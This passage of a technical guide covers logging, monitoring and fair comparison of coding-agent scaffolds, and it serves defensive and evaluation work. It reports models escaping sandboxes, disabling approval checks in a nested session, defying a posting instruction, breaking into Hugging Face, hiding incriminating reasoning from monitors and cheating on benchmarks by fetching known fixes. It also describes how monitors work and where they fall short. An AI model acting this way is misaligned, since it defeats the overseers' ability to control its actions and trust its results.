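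Other tests also find that early warnings are weak. *CatchBench* (a different Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored failure detectors on partial runs, using a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. On coding tasks the detectors scored between 0.534 and 0.818. On the same scale, an outside monitor in *Last Step Matters* (2026) scored 0.680 halfway through web research tasks, compared with 0.560 for the agent's own stated confidence. By the end of the run the agent's confidence scored higher, at 0.933 against the monitor's 0.806.

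### Seeing the answer and not using it

Researchers can more easily study how agents misuse available information if they plant the information themselves. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer and colleagues put a complete solution into each task's environment, usually as a file called `solution.sh` in the working folder. They counted how often agents saw the solution and how often agents opened or ran it.

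On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the solution file in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. On AppWorld, where the solution was available through a documented command, the open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5 per cent of runs but called the command in 0.5 per cent.

Suspicion of a trap doesn't explain why the models left the file unused. Another model read their reasoning after each time they saw the file and found no case of suspicion. In more than 96 per cent of the SWE-bench runs where the model didn't use the file, it never mentioned the file either.

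The scaffold comparison used SWE-bench Verified with the solution file in place. Each cell is a percentage of runs.

| Model and scaffold | Solved, bash only | Solved, with editor | Used the file, bash only | Used the file, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Terminus | 46.9 | 50.9 | 17.4 | 11.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, SWE-agent | 12.0 | 48.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| Fine-tuned Command A, Terminus | 42.7 | 44.6 | 21.5 | 19.0 |
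| Fine-tuned Command A, SWE-agent | 25.2 | 35.2 | 11.1 | 5.4 |

These results correct the figure given earlier for the fine-tuned model in bash-only Terminus. The paper's text gives 46.9 per cent, but its full results list that score for gpt-oss-120b. On the unmodified benchmark, the fine-tuned model scored 34.1 per cent in Terminus and 23.2 per cent in SWE-agent, so the gap between the two bash-only scaffolds is about half as large as the earlier figure suggested.

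In all four cases, adding a file editor made agents less likely to use the solution. The researchers say that removing the editor roughly doubles how often agents use the solution, which is true in SWE-agent but not in Terminus. They suggest that a model with an editor goes straight to editing, while a model with only bash has to look around first. But the editor also raised the success rate every time, including on the unmodified benchmark wherever they tested both versions. So agents' greater attention to their surroundings is a weak argument for giving them only bash, at least with these models.

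Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high also increased its use of the file on Terminal-Bench from 11 to 37 per cent. An instruction to explore and then investigate every discovered file raised use from 23 to 37 per cent and the score on the unmodified tasks from 40.0 to 44.5 per cent.

A builder shouldn't want an agent to act on everything it finds, because hostile text in a file could then mislead the agent more easily. Reading an unexpected file is much safer than running it.

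### Checks to place early in a run

The checks below are based on how the runs failed. None of these studies tested them as a set, so a builder should try them on real tasks before keeping them.

With a median decisive error at step 7, and often no chance to recover afterwards, the first check belongs before the agent changes anything. The prompt can require the model to list the facts its plan depends on and test each with a command. For the two failures described above, these would have been enough:

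```
pwd; id -un
git rev-parse --show-toplevel
test -w /srv && echo "/srv is writable"
```

The first line prints the current folder and the user's name, and the scaffold can run it at the start of every task. The second fails outside a Git repository. The third would have shown Gemini that it could write to `/srv`.

The model should also turn the task's requirements into commands before it starts work. In the shared-directory task, the agent wrote its check at the end and tested the folder it had built. A check written at the start would have tested `/srv/shared`, the path given in the task. The scaffold can store these commands outside the workspace, run them every ten steps or so, and return the results. Most will fail early on because the work isn't finished, so the model should treat the failures as a list of what remains. The commands won't catch a requirement that the model misread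 at the start.

Each result should show the command's exit code and the folder where it ran. A pipeline normally returns the exit code of its last command, so if a test fails and the filter after it succeeds, the scaffold receives 0. Starting each shell with `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline return a nonzero code instead, but it also causes some false alarms when `grep` finds no match.

If an error persists after about five repair steps, the scaffold can prompt the model to state the assumed cause and run one command that could disprove it. The scaffold should do this without ending the run, since half of the successful recoveries took at least that long.

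When the model declares that it has finished, the scaffold should rerun the stored requirement checks in a fresh shell and return any failure to the model instead of ending the run. It should also offer a second finish phrase to report that the task is incomplete. In the smallest loop, a model can end a run itself only by submitting, so one that has run out of ideas can't stop without presenting incomplete work as finished.

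## Recording and supervising a run

Checks written before a run can catch only the mistakes their author expected. To find other mistakes, or to work out how a run went wrong, a reviewer needs to know what the model saw at each step, what it wrote, what the scaffold executed, and what changed as a result. The scaffold can save the first three because they pass through it. The changes happen inside the sandbox, so someone has to collect them separately.

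A reviewer with only some of this information can easily misread a run. In the failed website task described earlier, the `cd` command looked correct, and only the current folder would have shown that the agent was in the wrong place.

### What the model saw

If a loop only appends messages, the log and the model's input are the same list. A reviewer can see the model's input at step 30 by reading the list up to that step. The list doesn't hold quite everything, though. The scaffold may clip long output, so it should save the full text first, and settings such as the reasoning effort are sent separately.

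A scaffold that edits old messages needs to record both the original output and the edited history. One version of the scaffold that Fan and colleagues built permanently discards old command output. Suppose an agent reads at step 12 that it must not change a certain file, then changes it at step 40. The agent may have ignored the warning, or the scaffold may have removed it by then. A reviewer can tell which happened only by comparing the two records. If the agent ignored the warning, the scaffold needs a stricter check. If the warning was removed, it needs a different rule for shortening the history.

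The scaffold should also keep every version of a summary and note which steps each one replaced, because summaries can change during a run. In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, for example, the model updates its previous summary and drops facts that no longer hold. Some text, such as the plan attached to each call, never enters the history, so the saved conversation doesn't include everything the model received.

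The most reliable record is a copy of each request exactly as the scaffold sent it. For the earlier 40-step example, that is 860,000 tokens, or about 3.5 megabytes at four characters a token. At the same rate, a run of 475 calls would need about 450 megabytes. For runs of that length, the scaffold can store each message once under a number and list the numbers it sent:

```
call 41
  sent      system, task, summary-3, messages 29-40, plan-6
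  replaced  messages 1-28 (by summary-3)
  settings  model version, reasoning effort, output limit
```

### Sub-agents and closed products

A sub-agent is a second model run that the first one starts, often to search a codebase or test an idea. It has its own history and returns a short report. The main log contains the assignment and the report but none of the work in between, so each sub-agent needs its own full log, linked to the step that started it.

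If the scaffold offers a named tool for starting sub-agents, it can create that log automatically. But a model with shell access can also start another agent by running an ordinary command. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that launched a second Codex session from inside its own, using an option that switches off approval checks, although it didn't need that option to do the job. The outer log may show only one command where the inner session took many steps. Keeping agent programs and model API keys out of the sandbox prevents most of these launches.

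Users of a closed product can usually see the conversation, but not necessarily the system prompt, the hidden reminders or the rules for shortening the history. If the product lets them choose the address it sends model requests to, a proxy at that address can save every request and reply, but not reasoning that the provider keeps on its own servers. A company that must be able to reconstruct its runs should check what a product lets it record before choosing it.

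### Fewer actions, sometimes larger ones

Fan and colleagues' counts from SWE-bench Verified give some idea of how much a reviewer would have to read. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the full set of predefined tools and the second is for bash alone. The calls and repeat edits are averages per task. The last column is the median size of the largest edit in a run.

| Model | Calls | Repeat edits to the same file | Lines in the largest edit |
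|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 54.6 → 22.3 | 3.3 → 0.4 | 26 → 13 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 65.8 → 84.6 | 2.8 → 2.2 | 22 → 24 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 98.4 → 67.1 | 4.6 → 1.5 | 18 → 54 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 57.8 → 50.2 | 3.0 → 1.3 | 87 → 68 |

The 550B model made 32 per cent fewer calls with bash alone, but its largest edit was three times as long. Reviewing the bash log would be faster only if its calls took, on average, less than about 47 per cent longer to read.

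The other models don't show this trade-off. The 120B model made more calls with bash, and its edits stayed about the same size, so its reviewer would have more to read. The 30B model and Mistral made fewer calls and smaller edits, but many of their bash-only runs ended before they had edited anything.

All four models returned to the same file less often with bash, which leaves the reviewer fewer intermediate versions to follow, but they also replaced or created whole files more often. On Terminal-Bench, this rose from 51 to 76 per cent of the 550B model's file-writing actions. If a command rewrites a 300-line file to change three lines, the log shows all 300 without marking which three changed.

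The predefined tools also write part of the record. In Fan and colleagues' scaffold, the edit tool returns a diff showing the lines removed and added, and the scaffold adds the file to a list of changed files. Edits made through bash return no diff and aren't added to the list. In a run that uses only bash, the list stays empty, so a reviewer can tell that edits are missing. A run that mixes both kinds of edit is more misleading, because the list can look complete even when it omits files changed through bash.

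### One change, two records

Suppose a project has to read dates with the day first, and the old pattern appears in two files. With predefined tools, the log might contain four calls:

```
read_file(path="src/dates.py")
edit_file(path="src/dates.py", old_text="%m/%d/%Y", new_text="%d/%m/%Y")
read_file(path="src/report.py")
edit_file(path="src/report.py", old_text="%m/%d/%Y", new_text="%d/%m/%Y")
```

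In bash, the model could make the same change with one script:

```
python3 - <<'EOF'
from pathlib import Path
for path in Path("src").glob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
    path.write_text(text.replace("%m/%d/%Y", "%d/%m/%Y"))
EOF
```

The four calls name both files, and a program can sort them into reads and edits without interpreting any code. The edit tool also rejects a change if the old text appears more than once in the file, unless the call specifies replacing every copy.

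The script names no file and prints nothing. If `src` also contains `us_import.py`, which has to read American dates, the script breaks it, and the log looks the same as if that file didn't exist. If a file uses Windows line endings, running the script on Linux also changes every line ending in it. A reviewer could miss both problems even after reading the script carefully. A list of changed files, with the number of lines changed in each, would make them obvious.

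The larger the change, the stronger the case for the script. Across 40 files, the typed version takes 80 calls, and a tired reviewer may miss an edit that differs from the rest. The script applies one rule everywhere, so the reviewer can judge the rule once and then check the diff for exceptions. When each edit needs its own decision, separate calls are easier to follow.

Scripts are also harder to classify. Fan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label agents' steps, and three people checked the labels. They agreed with 93 to 99 per cent of the labels on SWE-bench, where each turn got one of five, and 80 to 97 per cent on Terminal-Bench, where each call got one of ten. The tasks and the sets of labels both differed, so shell commands may not have caused the disagreement. But a single label can't describe a command that writes a program, runs it and deletes a file. A builder can reduce the problem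 by instructing the model not to combine an edit with an installation, a deletion or a push.

Fan and colleagues didn't test whether people or monitors judge typed calls more accurately than scripts, and OpenAI's accounts of its own monitoring don't compare scaffolds. A researcher could test this by planting the same faults in both kinds of record and measuring how many faults reviewers find and how long they take. Until then, the number and size of the actions are only a rough guide to how easy a run is to check.

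### What a command leaves out

The text of a command often doesn't determine its effects, as with the test runs and package installations discussed earlier. In the keystroke format that Pi and colleagues describe for Terminus 2, a log entry may consist of the letter `y` and the Enter key. A reviewer needs the previous screen to know which prompt this input answered.

A command can also do less than it appears to. In one of OpenAI's examples, a model whose searches had all hung ran a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill. The command timed out without taking effect, so a reviewer who saw only the command text would have wrongly recorded damage.

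Three further records cover most of what the commands leave out.

| Record | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| File differences | Which files changed, and how | Files that the agent created and deleted between two snapshots |
| Process records | Which programs ran, what started them, and what is still running | Changes a program made without starting another one |
| Network logs | Which addresses the agent contacted, when, and how much data it sent | The content of encrypted traffic, unless a proxy decrypts it |

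The simplest way to record file changes is to compare the workspace before and after each command. Git can do this, but `git status` omits ignored files by default and everything outside the repository. The agent can also alter the repository's history, so the snapshots should go in a separate repository that the agent can't write to. For a container, `docker diff` lists every path that the run added, changed or deleted, but it doesn't show the contents and leaves out folders mounted from the host.

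Process records come from the operating system. On Linux, the audit system can log each program that starts, with its arguments and the process that started it. These records would show the second agent session in OpenAI's example, or a web server still holding a port. They wouldn't show files that a Python script deleted directly, because that doesn't start a new program.

A sandbox that sends all traffic through a proxy can produce the network log as a by-product. The log shows traffic to the code host whatever command the model uses to push, but the reviewer also needs the host's own log to see what arrived.

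These records don't depend on the scaffold's interface, so a bash-only agent can have the same ones as an agent with predefined tools. They remove much of the disadvantage of an unreadable script, but somebody has to set them up, whereas an edit tool can return its diff automatically.

### Watching long runs at OpenAI

Live supervision makes it possible to stop a run before it does harm. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that it had changed its approach for a model designed to work alone for very long periods, because the model took unwanted actions during limited internal use. OpenAI's evaluations had not revealed these actions, and the company paused access.

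In one case, OpenAI had instructed the model to post its results only on Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a pull request on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another case, the model got around a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable on their own. OpenAI concluded that judging one action at a time doesn't reliably show where a long run is heading.

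OpenAI's new monitor reads the whole trajectory as it grows and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity, but it gives no rates. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the first weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging but covers only what the company could detect.

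OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and trained a model to do better. This is a good reason to give the monitor the user's full original request at every check, even if the agent has only a summary of it.

Having a monitor repeatedly read the whole history costs money. In the 40-step example, doing so after every tenth step would take 108,000 tokens, about an eighth of the agent's own input. Checking after every step would roughly double the total input. The builder can have the monitor check less often while the agent is reading and searching, and immediately after a command that reaches the network or changes many files.

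### When the written reasoning tells less

A model's written reasoning can make a monitor's job much easier. In the security check case, the model openly explained what it was doing, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, but reviewers can't count on newer models to do the same.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026), Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI responded by calling for audit methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning. It also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power.

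OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests. But fewer flags are weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model's reasoning reveals less.

Some providers return a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, and even the summary can be missing. In tests that the UK's AI Security Institute contributed to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), up to 80 per cent of summaries were missing from long simulated cyber runs. The institute warned that this could undermine monitoring based on summaries if it also happens in ordinary use. The institute could generally understand Astra's full reasoning, but found more unclear phrases than with earlier models. It also had preliminary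 evidence that the reasoning becomes less readable later in a multi-step run. It didn't complete its tests of monitoring on agent tasks.

The log should mark where the model's reasoning is missing, so that a reviewer doesn't assume the step needed none. The scaffold can also require the model to state briefly what each command is for, as Terminus 2 does with its analysis and plan. The stated purpose may not be the model's real reason, but the reviewer can compare it with what the command changed.

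### How fast an alert has to be

In October 2026, OpenAI described its internal system more fully in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The first of the system's several layers uses probes to look for patterns in the model's internal activity, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to step in.

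OpenAI replayed an incident in which its agents had escaped their sandbox and later broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to BusinessToday, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the point when the break-in originally happened. The test favours the system, because OpenAI knew about the incident when it expanded the system.

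A case from September is better evidence, since it happened during real training. A model used a network configuration error to reach the internet. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going.

Fifteen minutes is quick for a run that lasts days but too slow for an ordinary bug fix, which a leading model can finish in under ten minutes. For short runs, the sandbox and permission rules have to prevent damage, and most review happens after the run.

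A builder who uses a model through an API can't normally attach probes to its internal activity, but can copy the other parts: a cheap model that reads recent steps, a stronger one that reads the full record when the first raises a concern, and a person who can stop the run. The person is easy to neglect, but an alert is useless if nobody reads it. According to OpenAI's system card, its monitoring pages people who can stop the work. These monitors look for actions that cross a boundary, so they don't replace the requirement checks from the previous section.

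### A minimum record for every run

| When | What to save |
|---|---|
| At the start | Task text, model and scaffold versions, settings, container image, starting commit |
| At each model call | The exact request, the complete reply, any reasoning the provider returns, token counts |
| At each command | The exact text, folder, start and end times, exit code, full output, any approval or refusal |
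| After each command | Changed files and their diffs |
| Throughout | Programs started and network addresses contacted |
| For each sub-agent | The same record, linked to the step that started it |
| At the end | Reason for stopping, final diff, test results, programs still running |

The scaffold should write this record to a place the agent can't change. If the scaffold runs outside the container, as mini-SWE-agent can, it only needs to avoid mounting the log folder inside the container. The log may contain passwords or private data that a command printed, so it needs restricted access and a deletion date.

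A builder could reasonably leave out the process and network records for an occasional run in a disposable container with the network off. The requests, replies, command output and diffs are worth keeping for every run, because they take little space and can't be reliably recreated later.

### A review routine

1. Read the final diff before the agent's own report, and compare the list of changed files with the task. An unexpected file is often the quickest sign of a problem.
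2. Run the requirement checks in a fresh copy of the environment. This finds results that depend on something the agent installed or left running.
3. Look through the network log, the list of programs and the refused actions for anything the task doesn't explain.
4. Read in full every command that deleted something, contacted another system or changed several files, with its diff alongside. Searches and reads usually need only a glance.
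5. Compare each claim in the agent's report with the output it rests on. If the agent filtered that output, check the unfiltered version.
6. If the run failed, start at the first visible error and work backwards, because the decisive mistake usually came several steps earlier. Check what the model could still see at that step before deciding whether to change the prompt, the history rules or the model.

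Most small repairs need only the first two steps and a quick look at the third. A reviewer who handles many runs should also apply the whole routine to a few successful ones picked at random, because people otherwise have no reason to open the log of a run that passed its tests.

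## Comparing two scaffolds fairly

With complete run records, a builder can compare two scaffolds task by task instead of relying on published scores, which often depend on more than the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

A fair comparison takes six steps:

1. Before running anything, write down the change under test, the tasks, the measure of success and the definition of cheating.
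2. Fix the model version, its host, the reasoning effort, the containers, the network access, and the limits on steps, tokens, money and time.
3. Change one thing and keep the rest of the scaffold the same.
4. Try both versions on a few spare tasks and read the failures, to find faults in the setup.
5. Run the same tasks under both designs, then repeat every run at least once with nothing changed.
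6. Report success, cost and rule-breaking together, along with the number of tasks on which the designs disagreed.

Giving two scaffolds the same token or step limit can still favour one of them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han found that Claude Code sent about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sent about 800, so an equal token limit would tend to leave Claude Code fewer steps. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104, so an equal step limit could hurt mini-SWE-agent. A reasonable solution is to enforce the limit that matters in real use, set the others high enough that runs rarely reach them, and count the runs that do.

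Reading the failures can also reveal a small, fixable cause. OpenCode's deficit of 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B probably came partly from how it handled replies that hit the output limit. Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four OpenCode runs ended this way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs, though the difference was not quite statistically significant.

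### Counting the disagreements

In the study by Fan and colleagues, the 550B Nemotron model solved 45 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks (50.56 per cent) with bash alone and 40 (44.94 per cent) with predefined tools. The standard error of a rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 5.3 percentage points for a rate near 45 per cent. If the two versions had attempted separate sets of 89 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 7.5 points, which is larger than the observed difference of 5.6 points.

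Because both versions attempted the same tasks, a paired test is possible. McNemar's test ignores every task that both versions solved or both failed. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only bash solved and *c* the number that only the predefined tools solved. If neither version is better, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

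```
p = 2 × [C(b+c, 0) + C(b+c, 1) + ... + C(b+c, m)] / 2^(b+c)
    m = the smaller of b and c; if the result exceeds 1, p = 1
```

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

The two totals show only that *b* − *c* = 5. The table shows what a lead of five or ten tasks would mean with different numbers of disagreements.

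| Lead | Only A solved | Only B solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 5 tasks | 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 5 tasks | 15 | 10 | 0.42 |
| 10 tasks | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 tasks | 15 | 5 | 0.041 |
| 10 tasks | 20 | 10 | 0.099 |

A five-task lead can't be significant, because even if one scaffold wins all five disagreements, the p-value is 0.063. Fan and colleagues accordingly found no significant difference. A ten-task lead is significant with 20 disagreements but not with 30, because a lead of that size is more likely to arise by chance when there are more disagreements.

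A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the versions are equally good. With 15 disagreements, a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from bash being 3 points worse to 14 points better. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model solved 18 more tasks with bash, and the difference was significant, so the two versions must have disagreed on fewer than about 75 of the 500 tasks. With 120 disagreements, the same 18-task difference would have had a p-value of about 0.12.

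### Two versions of one scaffold

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, reports the disagreements between two configurations of one scaffold, Yuj, run with the same model, tools and tasks. The control kept the full history and stopped when the history filled the context window. The modified version shortened old command output once the history filled half the window, interrupted the model when it repeated itself or stalled, and corrected a few predictable problems with commands.

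The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 480 seconds per task.

| Context window | Control solved | Modified solved | Only modified | Only control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 34 | 5 | below 0.0001 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 20 | 9 | 0.061 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 9 | 10 | 1 |

The modified version helped a lot when the context window was small but made no visible difference when it was large. This agrees with Fan and colleagues' results on context management. With the largest window, 19 tasks changed outcome even though the totals differed by only one.

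The builder should choose the test in advance, because anyone choosing afterwards could report whichever result they liked. In the middle row, McNemar's test falls just short of significance, but the 95 per cent interval that Lewis also calculated for the difference runs from 0.6 to 13.0 points, which excludes zero.

Lewis changed three things together, so the study can't show how much the interruptions contributed. With the smallest window, the control's runs stopped early, so the modified version took about twice as many turns and read 80.7 million tokens, compared with 37.8 million for the control. The gain is real for someone limited to a small window, but it took more work to achieve.

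Tasks from the same repository may also succeed or fail together, so treating them as independent coin tosses may be wrong. When Lewis compared repository averages instead of individual tasks, the gain in solved tasks with the smallest window was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

### Repeating the runs

Lewis ran each task once per configuration, so the study doesn't measure how much outcomes would change on a second attempt. Liu and Han measured this by rerunning scaffolds with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13 per cent of tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13 per cent, while switching models changed 26 per cent.

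Two scaffolds solving different tasks is weak evidence that each has its own strengths, because repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve different tasks. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three models in six scaffolds. Qwen3-Coder solved 79 different tasks across the six scaffolds, but only five of those were solved in every scaffold. With GLM-4.7-F, only 15 tasks were solved in every scaffold. Some of that variation could come from the scaffolds.

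A difference between scaffolds that is significant in one run can also lose significance when another run is added. In their first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on about 445 tasks, Liu and Han found that all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by 3.4 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.024. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

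With repeated runs, each task has a success rate instead of a single yes or no, so McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The builder can average the runs for each task, as in the pilot described earlier, and calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling these averages, so that five attempts at one task still count as one task.

The number of tasks limits which differences a comparison can detect. Liu and Han calculated that, with one run per scaffold and disagreement on 14 per cent of tasks, 445 tasks give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about five points. With 45 tasks, the chance stays below 80 per cent however large the difference is. By a similar rough calculation, Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks are enough to detect a difference of 11 or 12 points, and detecting Fan and colleagues' 5.6-point difference would take close to 400 tasks.

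### Time limits

A time limit can make a slower scaffold look less capable. In an early abstract of *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re report that switching OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget closed the gap. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) qualify this in the later paper. A longer time limit closed a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4, but only reduced a 30-point gap to five points for GPT-5.4 mini.

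More than half of the failed runs in their tests timed out, and for some scaffolds about 68 per cent did. A scaffold can run out of time because it makes more model calls, waits longer for commands, or is tested on a day when the model's provider is slow. Alternating between the two scaffolds on the same machines reduces the effect of a slow provider on the comparison.

Speed still matters if a user is waiting for the result. In that case, the comparison should include scores at both the real time limit and a much longer one, so that readers can tell a slow scaffold from one that can't do the task.

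### What a shared scaffold measures

It makes sense to compare models by running them all in one minimal scaffold, as SWE-bench's bash-only leaderboard does. But a model may do better in a scaffold its developer built for it, so the shared scaffold can understate its best performance.

On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent in Codex CLI and 78.2 in Terminus 2, while Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1 in Claude Code and 80.4 in Terminus 2. So GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead when each model uses its developer's scaffold, and Claude 5 Fable is ahead when both use Terminus 2. Each score has a published uncertainty of about two points, so either lead could be due to chance. The time limits may partly explain why both models scored lower in Terminus 2.

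METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether its own general scaffolds put models at a disadvantage. It measured the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes on half its attempts. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in a plain ReAct loop. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold that uses other model calls to propose and rate actions before it takes one.

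METR then resampled the results many times and counted how often the developer's scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent. Neither difference was significant.

METR also read runs where the developers' scaffolds did much worse and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, so it rescored them. Raising Claude Code's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

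These results may not generalise far. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so METR compared each developer's scaffold with the METR scaffold that seemed to suit the model better. METR also didn't test GPT-5-Codex, which may be better suited to Codex. Developers build these products for interactive use, but the test had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more work.

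More recent results from Liu and Han support the same conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code was about two points ahead of each of the others, but the differences were not significant after correction. Testing a model in a shared scaffold therefore doesn't always understate its performance much. Someone who needs to know a model's best performance should still test it in the developer's scaffold too.

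### Reporting cost and cheating with the score

A score alone doesn't show how much a small gain cost. Over two runs with GLM-5.3-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 36. Counting the cost of failed attempts, Liu and Han put the cost per success at 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code's five extra successes therefore cost about 25 yuan each, if the difference isn't due to chance.

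Cheating can change the result even more. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested with that scaffold. METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. According to R&D World, the model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on that rule.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
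|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, leaving out the runs also discarded data from some of the most informative tasks, so it was not a neutral compromise.

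Whether cheating counts as success can reverse a comparison of scaffolds. Suppose scaffold A passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating, and scaffold B passes 55, one by cheating. A leads by five tasks if cheating counts as success and trails by four if it doesn't. Evaluators should apply one written definition of success to both scaffolds, have someone who doesn't know which scaffold produced a run check the flagged cases, and report the number of cheating runs separately.

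Preventing cheating is better where possible. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the real repair on GitHub in 312 of 439 attempts, while Claude models did so in four of 445. The DeepSeek and Qwen runs that fetched the repair passed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for those that never used the network. Liu and Han discarded all these scores and blocked access at the network level after finding that an instruction in the prompt was not enough.

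### When the benchmark is at fault

A careful comparison can still mislead if the tasks are faulty. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), version 2.1 fixed problems in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. (The dataset page on Harbor lists 26.) Some tasks depended on outside software or websites that had changed. Eight had too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid solution. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests checked for the output of Spark SQL.

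Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and scaffold on both versions. The rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958, but some combinations moved by up to three places. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, while the two weakest combinations lost accuracy. Most of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs made little difference for agents that rarely solved such tasks.

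A builder therefore can't compare one scaffold's score on version 2.0 with another's on 2.1. An older comparison where both scaffolds ran on 2.0 is still usable, but some of the failures came from flaws in the benchmark. If the raw runs are still available, the result is worth recalculating without the 28 tasks.

SWE-bench Verified has more serious problems. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that models had seen some of the tasks in training and that some of the tests were faulty. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

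Exposure in training distorts comparisons between models the most, because one model may have trained on more of the answers than another. Two scaffolds compared on the same model share its exposure. But if the model has memorized a repair, it may solve the task in either scaffold, and if a test rejects correct repairs, it may fail in both. Such tasks can make the scaffolds look more alike than they would on unfamiliar code. Lewis adds that pairing doesn't show whether one configuration makes better use of what the model has memorized.

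Large differences on SWE-bench Verified are therefore more trustworthy than small ones. Mistral's 23-point loss without predefined tools is hard to attribute to the benchmark. The near-ties between scaffolds with the strongest closed models are weaker evidence, because memorization could also produce them. A bash-only score of 97 per cent also does not establish that bash would be enough on a private codebase.

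The original 2024 comparison of SWE-agent with a plain shell is less exposed to this problem. It used SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the same issues, but GPT-4 Turbo solved only 11 to 18 per cent of the tasks, so it can't have solved many from memory.

A team's own recent repairs make better tasks for a new comparison than either public benchmark, because they won't be in the model's training data and the scaffolds' developers won't have seen them. The team can take issues it closed after the model's training cutoff, restore the code from before each repair, and keep the tests that came with the repair. Someone should check that the tests accept more than one correct solution. Fifty such tasks are too few to detect a small difference between the scaffolds.
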